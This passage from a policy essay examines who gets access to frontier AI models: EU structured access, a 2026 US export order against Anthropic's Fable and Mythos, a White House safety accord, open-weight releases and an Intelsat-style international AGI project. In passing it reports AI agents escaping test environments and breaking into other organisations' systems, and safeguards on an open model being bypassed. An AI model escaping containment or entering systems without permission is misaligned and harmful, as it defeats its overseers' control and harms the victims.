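The EU has begun to build part of this itself. The Commission and ENISA are working on a blueprint for "structured access", in which approved outsiders use or test a model under controlled conditions without receiving a copy. The blueprint includes a secure testing platform, which Techzine reported should be ready by the end of 2026. The platform would deal with the question that ENISA and Anthropic spent the summer discussing, so the next negotiation could start at a later stage, although a developer would still have to supply the model.

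The EU's AI Act may help with that. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand access to advanced models and compel their providers to reduce risks. In May its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission would use these powers to get access to Mythos "if needed". When ENISA got access, he credited "constructive collaboration", though a company may well be more willing to cooperate once the Commission can compel it to.

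The Commission's supervisory power lets officials examine a model's risks and check whether the provider is obeying the Act. It does not give a Spanish water company the right to search its own control software with Mythos, or let ENISA do so on the company's behalf. Giving defenders a right of access would require a separate rule that also said who qualified and what they would pay.

### A duty to sell what the company uses

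Cotra would require developers to sell outsiders any model they use internally, so that no company could pull ahead through exclusive use of a far better model.

Mythos Preview is an awkward case for the rule. Anthropic's staff had been using it for weeks before the announcement to search other people's software for flaws. In April, the rule would have required the company either to sell the model to anyone, including attackers, without adequate safeguards, or to stop using it.

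The rule would need an exception for testing, because a developer has to run a model to discover that it is dangerous. Some tests are also uses, such as searching OpenBSD for flaws. Read literally, the rule would also have allowed Anthropic to lend Mythos to its 50 partners as long as its own staff didn't use it. That outcome would have had some merit, because the partners could have gone on finding flaws while Anthropic gave up the advantage that concerns Cotra most, using Mythos for its own research.

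Since June, Anthropic has sold the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable, and approved users can also get Mythos. Fable's safeguards send many requests about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost the same. They scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research, so a buyer of Fable gets nearly all of the model's general ability. If Cotra's rule allowed safeguards for a few dangerous subjects, Anthropic could probably have complied from 9 June, when Fable 5 went on sale, and the period of exclusive use would have lasted a little over two months.

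Such an exception would also weaken the rule where it matters most, because a company that wanted to overpower a government would need hacking and weapons research, and it could lawfully keep those abilities to itself. The company would also have a reason to call more and more subjects dangerous. Someone outside the company would have to approve each exception and check how staff used the unrestricted model. Cotra already wants a third party to verify compliance, and these tasks would make that party's job much larger.

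The law would also have to cover price and capacity. A company could offer a model to everyone at a price that nobody would pay, or reserve nearly all its computers for its own researchers. A fixed share of computing power for outside customers would prevent both, but when demand exceeds supply, the customers who pay most will still get most of it. In April 2026, Cotra's rule would have let both ENISA and criminal gangs buy Mythos on the first day, and many gangs have more to spend on hacking tools than a small country's health ministry has to spend on defence.

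## When a government cuts off a model: the June 2026 export order and the September accord

A rule requiring developers to sell their models would not protect buyers from the developer's own government. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models. The ban applied to people abroad, to foreigners working or studying in the United States without permanent residence, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

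The order came after Amazon researchers reported finding a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Amazon has no general vote at Anthropic, but its report led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's main product within days.

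On 26 June the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers began to get Fable back on 1 July.

### A licence requirement in a letter

Most export controls appear in published lists of goods and destinations, but the Commerce Department can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the instrument and notes that outsiders could read the June 2026 letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the letter the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

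The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited two legal grounds. One was a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Under the regulation, officials must find an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such users, but they don't have to publish their evidence. Lutnick did not say which military intelligence uses the two models would serve, or why a rule about a few countries justified excluding the citizens of every country except the United States.

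The department may also have lacked the power to issue such an order. The law treats sharing controlled blueprints with a foreign colleague in the United States as an export to the colleague's home country. But Fable's users receive only answers to their requests, not its weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

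The government's best reply is that people can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on huge numbers of its answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review doubts this argument, because the rules let a company give a foreign employee in America the finished, machine-readable version of a program, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein has suggested instead that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. That could justify blocking such answers, but it would hardly justify blocking the whole model.

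A company that receives such a letter has few ways to challenge it. It can apply for a licence and wait. It can appeal to the under secretary who runs the department's export bureau, but that official works for the secretary who signed the letter, and the order stays in force during the appeal. The 2018 Act also exempts these decisions from the law that normally lets people ask a court to overturn an agency's arbitrary actions. Courts can still hear claims that the department violated the constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. But in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a Chinese textile maker's claim that the department had exceeded its powers, and set a very strict standard for such claims.

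The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not an export. The department lifted the controls a week later, which made the question much less urgent. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

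In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an administration official said the government acted because it had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and wanted the model locked down until the government's own defences were stronger, perhaps within weeks. Some reports, based on anonymous sources, said the government also feared that a group linked to China might use the weakness to gain access to Mythos.

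There is a reasonable argument for acting before a hearing. If officials believe that a model sold worldwide could help someone break into a power grid, and the developer won't pause, a two-month hearing is too slow to be useful. An unnecessary pause inconveniences customers for some weeks, while an attack could kill people. Anthropic had itself kept Mythos Preview off the market in April because it feared misuse.

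Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the weakness was minor and that other models already on sale could do the same things. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Before the launch, it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with outsiders, including the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute. It complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

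Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and did much of the testing behind its claims. But the government has published no findings that contradict those claims, and Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. The order was also a poor fit for the danger, since its terms barred a Dutch hospital from using Fable but would have let an American criminal continue. The ban applied only to foreigners, and access stopped for everyone only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign.

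The two sides disagreed more about how a government should use such a power than about whether it should have it. Anthropic accepted in its statement that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". No such process existed, partly because the administration had decided against one. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release. The order explicitly avoided licensing, which his adviser David Sacks opposed because he thought the biggest companies would capture any licensing system. PPC Land reported that the order also cut the review period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier draft, after the industry objected. Ten days after the order was signed, the administration imposed a licence requirement on one company.

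A faster and fairer procedure could be modeled on aviation law. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's operating certificate at once. The airline then has two days to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must decide within five more days. On that timetable, Anthropic could have had a ruling by 19 June, eleven days before the government gave way. Reviewers of an order against an AI model would need security clearance and enough technical skill to test the model themselves, and few people have both.

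Some members of Congress want to write the government's power to cut off a model into law. In July, after an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked another company, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A law like this would settle whether access is an export. But it would do little for a developer or its users unless it also required written reasons and let them appeal to someone independent.

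### What Anthropic agreed to

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported Lutnick's conditions. Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, help to develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its side of the arrangement in more detail:

- Government evaluators get early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, and can test both before a broad release.
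- Anthropic tells officials quickly about serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse, and shows them its reports on attackers before it publishes them.
- It sets up teams to work on the government's research priorities and sets aside computing power for government tests.
- It works with officials and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

None of these commitments gives the government a veto, but Anthropic has strong reason to listen to a government evaluator's objections because the government has already shut the model off once. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* pointed out that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it chooses, and described the result as an "ad-hoc licensing regime". OpenAI also had to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of government concerns.

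Anthropic asked for strong regulation that would apply these rules equally to all leading developers. This would suit Anthropic, which has already accepted the burdens of the rules, but it would also benefit its customers. A hospital or bank that relies on a model can't find out in advance what would make the government withdraw it. Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a weakness is. A government could use the scale to decide when to act, although companies subject to those decisions would have written it.

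Users were also worse off. Anthropic says the improved safeguards block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. When Fable returned, most subscribers had it included in their plan only until 7 July, after which they had to pay extra for it.

### Customers and allies

The nationality rule created work that few businesses had expected. Under the letter, an insurer in Chicago that ran its claims software on Fable, for example, would have had to ensure that no employee on a temporary visa could use the model, even indirectly through software that sent it documents automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every such connection and to prepare for controls on other models. Most customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed available, but Greenberg Traurig warned that some would have to repeat their validation first.

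The order treated citizens of allied countries like any other foreign nationals. British users lost access to Fable even though British officials had helped test its safeguards. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that within a week more than 100 senior American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions. Some prominent critics called the order self-defeating, saying it pushed allies away and weakened their common defence.

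Governments were more guarded in public. The European Commission, still waiting for ENISA to get Mythos, said it looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic and could use OpenAI's cyber model in the meantime. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, added that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help design the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Trump told Axios that America was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way.

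A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere, which would gain from any move away from American models, said governments had concluded that they would work with the United States where they could and "build around what we can't". According to the German Marshall Fund analysis, Europe cannot achieve full technological independence, and governments are likely to move their national security data to domestic systems while leaving most commercial work with American suppliers. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American company Palantir with a French firm. That fits this pattern, though nothing suggests that the Fable order caused the decision. Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, so an American cut-off can also send customers to Chinese suppliers, which Washington does not control.

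Some allies can bargain for advance notice or a seat on a joint committee because they have something to withhold. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Germany, Japan and South Korea supply other things the chip industry needs. The invented country of 20 million people has nothing comparable. Its contract with Anthropic might promise a year's notice of any change, but the company could not have honoured that promise on 12 June without breaking American law.

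### The White House accord of 29 September

The administration's next large step was much gentler. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that models had accessed computer systems they were not supposed to. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI.

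Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to reports collected by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the leaders of Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor should check it independently. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

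The accord came without dates. On 3 December the White House announced some, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
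| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to apply. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

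### Who receives the audits, and who can punish

The reports go to the company's own board, and their influence depends on who chooses the directors. Musk controls more than four-fifths of the votes at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and Zuckerberg controls a majority at Meta. Either can replace a director who acts on an auditor's warning. At Anthropic, the trust picks most of the board, so a committee there could have more freedom. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee can already halt a release, and an external audit would give it a source of information other than staff.

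The arrangement resembles financial auditing, where a company also hires and pays its own auditor. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with false accounts, Congress created a public board in 2002 that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can fine or ban them. The auditor's opinion is published with the accounts, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord includes similar internal checks and a board committee, but no public report or inspector.

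The accord also sets no penalties. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that fell short but did not say what they were. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The follow-up task force includes senior officials, among them Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic, but the accord gives them nothing to enforce.

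Other authorities can impose fines, though not for breaking the accord. California can seek up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published safety framework. The European Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the task force, has long punished companies for deceiving consumers with public promises. It might try to do the same to a company that falsely claimed its models had been audited, but it would have a harder time bringing a case against one that promised only to "aim" to hold a meeting.

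### Self-regulation and the argument for it

James Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist, made the most detailed criticism in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026). He objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions, and that the rest of the world was absent when the decisions were made. As an example of how companies report on themselves, he cites OpenAI, which learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

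The internal layers also have a weakness, because the people who can act on a warning may have a reason not to. According to a New York Times investigation that Görgen cites, OpenAI employees warned managers, months before a serious intrusion in July, that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Under the accord, a similar warning should also reach a board committee, which is an improvement if the committee asks for it and staff feel safe enough to speak.

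The public seems to doubt that companies will restrain themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken shortly before the signing, in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The article also reported that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump.

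The administration argues that the companies can police themselves and that heavy rules would hold back a technology in which it wants America to lead. Trump called the accord "a form of protection" and compared it to a constitution. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". He also worries that large companies would capture the regulators, a concern that deserves more attention than it usually gets. A licence that costs $50 million in tests and lawyers is a small expense for Google but might put a start-up out of business, and the largest companies would have the most influence over the rules.

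A voluntary pact is also quick to make. Zuckerberg and the others went from an idea at a state dinner to a signed text in about a week, while Congress might need years. The signatories can change their methods as they learn what works, which matters because nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well. They also left open turning the measures into law later, and Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei both called the accord a start.

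These are good reasons to begin with a voluntary scheme, but not to keep the audit reports inside the companies. Requiring companies to send each report to a public authority would cost a start-up almost nothing beyond the audit itself. Legislators would also learn which controls worked, which they would need to know before writing a law.

The government's strongest sanction is still a letter like the one it sent in June. Such a letter can stop a product overnight, and the company may never learn exactly why. A board that receives a worrying audit therefore has a reason to keep it from officials, and Amazon's experience may discourage other outside testers from sharing what they find. Companies would have less to fear from disclosure if a statute set out what officials could do with a bad report and how a developer could appeal. The day before the signing, Amodei had taken suggestions for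 a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader, John Thune.

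## Publishing the weights: DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The letter of 12 June could shut off Fable because every request went to computers that Anthropic controlled. A letter can't shut off a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Holding a copy of the weights is the most secure kind of access because it doesn't depend on the developer keeping a promise, but that also means nobody can withdraw it from an attacker.

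### What the holder gets

A hospital with a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model in its own building without sending patients' records to anyone. It can also keep one version for as long as it likes. In August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek officially released its V4-Pro model, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes this release as replacing an earlier preview. A health ministry that had spent months testing the preview could keep using it.

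Anyone who has the weights can also alter the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the start-up Cursor used a Kimi model, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to help build its own coding agent. With open weights, the health ministry in the invented country could have trained the model to answer the rural nurses' questions about drug doses.

Publishing the weights also makes a model easier to inspect. Researchers can study its internal calculations and run as many tests as they can afford, without telling the developer what they are looking for. This should help them search for hidden loyalties.

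A download usually leaves out the training data. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their data and code, so that others can replicate them. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full account of the data that the standard definition of open source requires. Without it, someone who downloads a model can't rebuild it or check what the developer trained it on. Downloading a model also doesn't give them the computers to run it or any say over the next one.

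### Ten processors for one copy

DeepSeek says V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists the model's licence as MIT, which allows almost any use, including commercial use and alteration, as long as copies keep the copyright notice.

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in the fast memory of its AI processors. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, 1.6 trillion weights take up 0.8 terabytes. A common type of AI processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten of them.

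| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | 80-gigabyte processors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 142 gigabytes | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 gigabytes | 10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | 18 |

These figures are minimums, because DeepSeek stores the largest part of V4-Pro at 4 bits per parameter but most of the rest at 8, and every conversation needs additional memory. V4-Pro uses only 49 billion parameters, about 3% of the total, for each token of text. This greatly reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different parameters.

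Such processors usually come in servers of eight, so V4-Pro needs two servers. If each processor costs $30,000, the sixteen cost $480,000, before electricity, cooling and staff. A ministry, a university, a large hospital group or a rich criminal gang could pay that and run the model without help, but a rural clinic or an ordinary household could not. The invented country was paying $96 million a year for subscriptions, enough to buy 200 such pairs of servers. Whether 200 copies of the model could serve two million people depends on how heavily they used it.

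People who can't buy the hardware can rent it. If one cloud company turns them away, they can take the same model to another, which Fable's customers could not do. They can also wait for a smaller model or use a compressed version of a large one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the leading models within about a year. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 to fit on a single server with eight newer processors, mostly by storing them at 2.5 bits each. Compression like this usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

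### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of July's Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage that follows a model's basic training. The model became better at breaking into software as post-training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the later training exercises. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

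Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A comparison version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older K3 solved 33.3%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7%.

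The cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the model's improvement over K3. The comparison version had gained 57.2 points, and the released version still gained 47.7. On the most favourable reading, the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, someone who had been attacking networks with K3 in the summer could download a much better tool in November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis also found an improvement, scoring K3 at 41% on its index of cyber ability and K3.1 Pro at 64%.

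Keeping knowledge out of a model by removing training data is probably sturdier than training the model to refuse, because whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. K3's refusals were weak to begin with. According to TechInformed, British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Many of the skills that make a good hacker also make a good programmer, such as understanding unfamiliar code and persisting through a long task. Moonshot's customers pay for those skills, which is probably why the score stayed as high as 81%. A group with money and skill could also collect the filtered material from other sources and train its own copy of the model on it, which might recover many of the lost 9.5 points. Filtering before release makes misuse harder and may deter amateurs, but Moonshot's result gives little reason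 to think that filtering can keep a strong programming model from being a strong hacking model.

Maier reports that Moonshot's stated aim is that open weights should not enable cyberattacks beyond what available models can already do. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been on sale for at least three months. It also argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. This is a fair point, because a government that won't show its code to an American company can check it with K3.1 Pro on its own machines, without applying for access.

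The principle is a loose limit, though, because the permitted level rises every time a closed developer releases something better, whether or not anyone has repaired the flaws that the last generation of models could find. The comparison also leaves out the safeguards on closed models. Anthropic can close the account of someone who keeps trying to get past Fable's safeguards, but it's impossible to cut off someone running a downloaded copy that way. Maier points out that outsiders can't check a score on an in-house test, but developers rarely publish a with-and-without comparison at all, and others could easily copy the practice.

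### Rules for a file that anyone can copy

0.8 terabytes takes less than two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. If a developer published a model in the evening and found a serious danger the next morning, taking down the page would achieve very little, because others could already have copies. Rules therefore have to apply before publication, or to the few users large enough to be noticed.

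Both Kimi models had a short gap between launch and the release of their weights, when a rule could have worked. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, and the gap for K3.1 Pro was twelve days. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that the two governments' testers examined K3 during the July gap, while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. The testers could publish their findings, but they could not make Moonshot wait. A law might set a minimum testing period and let a regulator block the release of weights. To bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, it would have to be a Chinese law or part of an agreement that China joined.

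A publisher can enforce licence terms about money far more easily than terms about misuse. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls K3's licence restrictive, and K3.1 Pro also has a licence written by Moonshot. Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper that draws on Reuters, said Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and was seeking up to 30% of what they earned from K3 services on their clouds. Moonshot can make such a demand because those companies sell openly and it could sue them. It has no similar leverage over a gang running the model on sixteen processors in a warehouse.

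Governments face the same problem. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) reports that in July American officials accused Moonshot of covertly copying an Anthropic model to develop K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips. Even if the accusations are true and Washington punishes Moonshot, copies of K3 will keep working. Mozilla's report notes that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. A ban would have stopped law-abiding users such as American hospitals and universities, while foreign attackers could have kept using the copies they had downloaded.

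### Three months behind, or seven

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes each open model's score on a general index and finds the date when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December, the highest-scoring open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

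Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch AI's index and found that open models were an average of four months behind from January to May. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in cyber ability, where the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compared 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a test whose questions they have seen, so the private figure may be closer to the gap on unfamiliar work.

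In cybersecurity, this lag is the time defenders have to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to its chosen partners in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model was also strong at building complete attacks, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, reached a similar view of the risk. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

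By the time ENISA was testing Mythos 5, anyone with the hardware had been able to run GLM-5.3 for some weeks, so the agency had missed most of the head start that a restricted release gives.

A short lag is reassuring for the balance of power only while a few months make little difference to ability. If AI sped up AI research tenfold, as in the earlier example, an open model three months behind might be useless as a defence. These comparisons also include only models that are on sale. Raschka cautions that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the best existing systems is probably longer.

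### Protection from the developer, less from the state

Open weights protect people well against the company that made the model, and against a foreign government that wants the company to cut them off. They do much less to restrain a government that has its own copy. Meta, for example, could not stop American officials from using Llama 2 on federal employees' emails. Forethought recommends that models refuse to help anyone seize power, but a ruler who holds the weights could train that refusal out. The weights are also more useful to whoever has more computers. If each copy of V4-Pro needs ten processors, an agency with 100,000 could run 10,000 copies, while a university with sixteen could run one.

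A developer that holds back a model can still publish it later, but it can't take back weights it has already published. This is a good reason to wait but a poor reason never to publish, because most of the danger from a given model fades once defenders have used equally good models long enough to fix the vulnerabilities it can find. The present lag already creates such a wait by accident. Setting the length of the wait separately for each type of danger would be safer, because people can't be made resistant to a new virus the way software can be patched.

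The larger weakness is that a copy gives its holder no right to the next model, and developers change their release policies. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service, according to Edwards and Emberson's data. By October, Lambert was listing Muse among the open families. Alibaba has published the weights of some Qwen models but not those of Qwen3-Max. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. A company that gives away its main product needs another way to pay for the next one, which may be why Moonshot wants a share of the cloud companies' revenue.

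If the few companies that publish strong models all stopped, existing copies would keep running. They would stay useful for years for translating or sorting documents, but would soon be inadequate against attackers with newer models. A country that wants to be sure of a successor has to help make one. Mozilla's report describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Its members could decide what to train and whether to publish it, unlike people who download V4-Pro. But a model near the frontier costs far more than a national one, and few countries could pay for it alone.

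## A jointly governed project: an international AGI developer on the model of Intelsat

Governments that can't afford a frontier model alone could build one together and share the decisions about it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops this idea in detail and includes a draft treaty. Nine democracies would found the project, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, and every member would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval. Forethought took much of the design from Intelsat, the organisation through which governments built the first worldwide satellite network in the 1960s.

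The proposal is a research note that its author likened to work in progress and did not plan to pursue further. The author expected it to be "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". A specific proposal is still useful because some shock could suddenly make governments want such a project and leave them little time to design one.

### Why Forethought chose these features

Much of the reasoning for such a project comes from Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). If AI that does AI research improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could soon outmatch every army and economy, and whoever governed the project would in effect govern the world. Forethought treats this as one possibility among several and asks what kind of project would be safest if it happened. Readers who, like Kapoor and colleagues, expect institutions to slow AI's effects have less reason to accept such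 an unusual body.

Forethought wants governments in charge because company boards weren't designed to hold political power. A chief executive whose AI could do the work of an army might ignore the board. Forethought also expects that a government would take over a private AGI project anyway, probably in haste and without involving its allies.

Shared control by several governments is safer than control by one, because if one turned authoritarian, the others could resist. Forethought would limit the founders to democracies, partly because the United States is unlikely to give so much power to a body that includes every country. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

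A more debatable argument concerns how many people the project would represent. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from a coalition of democracies to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten. The arithmetic is about right, since the nine founding countries have roughly 760 million people. But comparing ratios makes leaving out more than seven billion people look minor. The argument is a good reason to make avoiding a dictator the first priority, but it does little to justify telling everyone else that their exclusion hardly matters.

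Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could seize power after AGI by creating digital citizens or raising children with robots. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations change.

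The charter would be temporary, since people could design a better institution after more thought and with AGI's help. Members would have to agree on a permanent charter within five years after building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft has no rule for what happens if they fail to agree.

Countries outside the project might fear conquest and respond by stealing the weights, cutting corners on safety or bombing data centres. To discourage this, the project would offer benefits to any country "in good standing", meaning one that attacked no member and trained no model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without permission. These countries would get cheap but restricted access, part of the profits, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would shut all other countries out of AI-related trade. The promise about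 sovereignty is the most valuable benefit but also the hardest to rely on, because non-members would have no way to enforce it.

### Intelsat's temporary agreement of 1964

The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it chose to involve other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), its main reasons were to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, to reach developing countries, and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to represent the United States in the new system. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

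COMSAT first wanted to own everything and lease channels to foreigners. European governments refused because this would have given COMSAT a monopoly (Hadar, 1991, *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System under the INTELSAT Agreements*). They settled for joint ownership, with votes in proportion to what each member paid.

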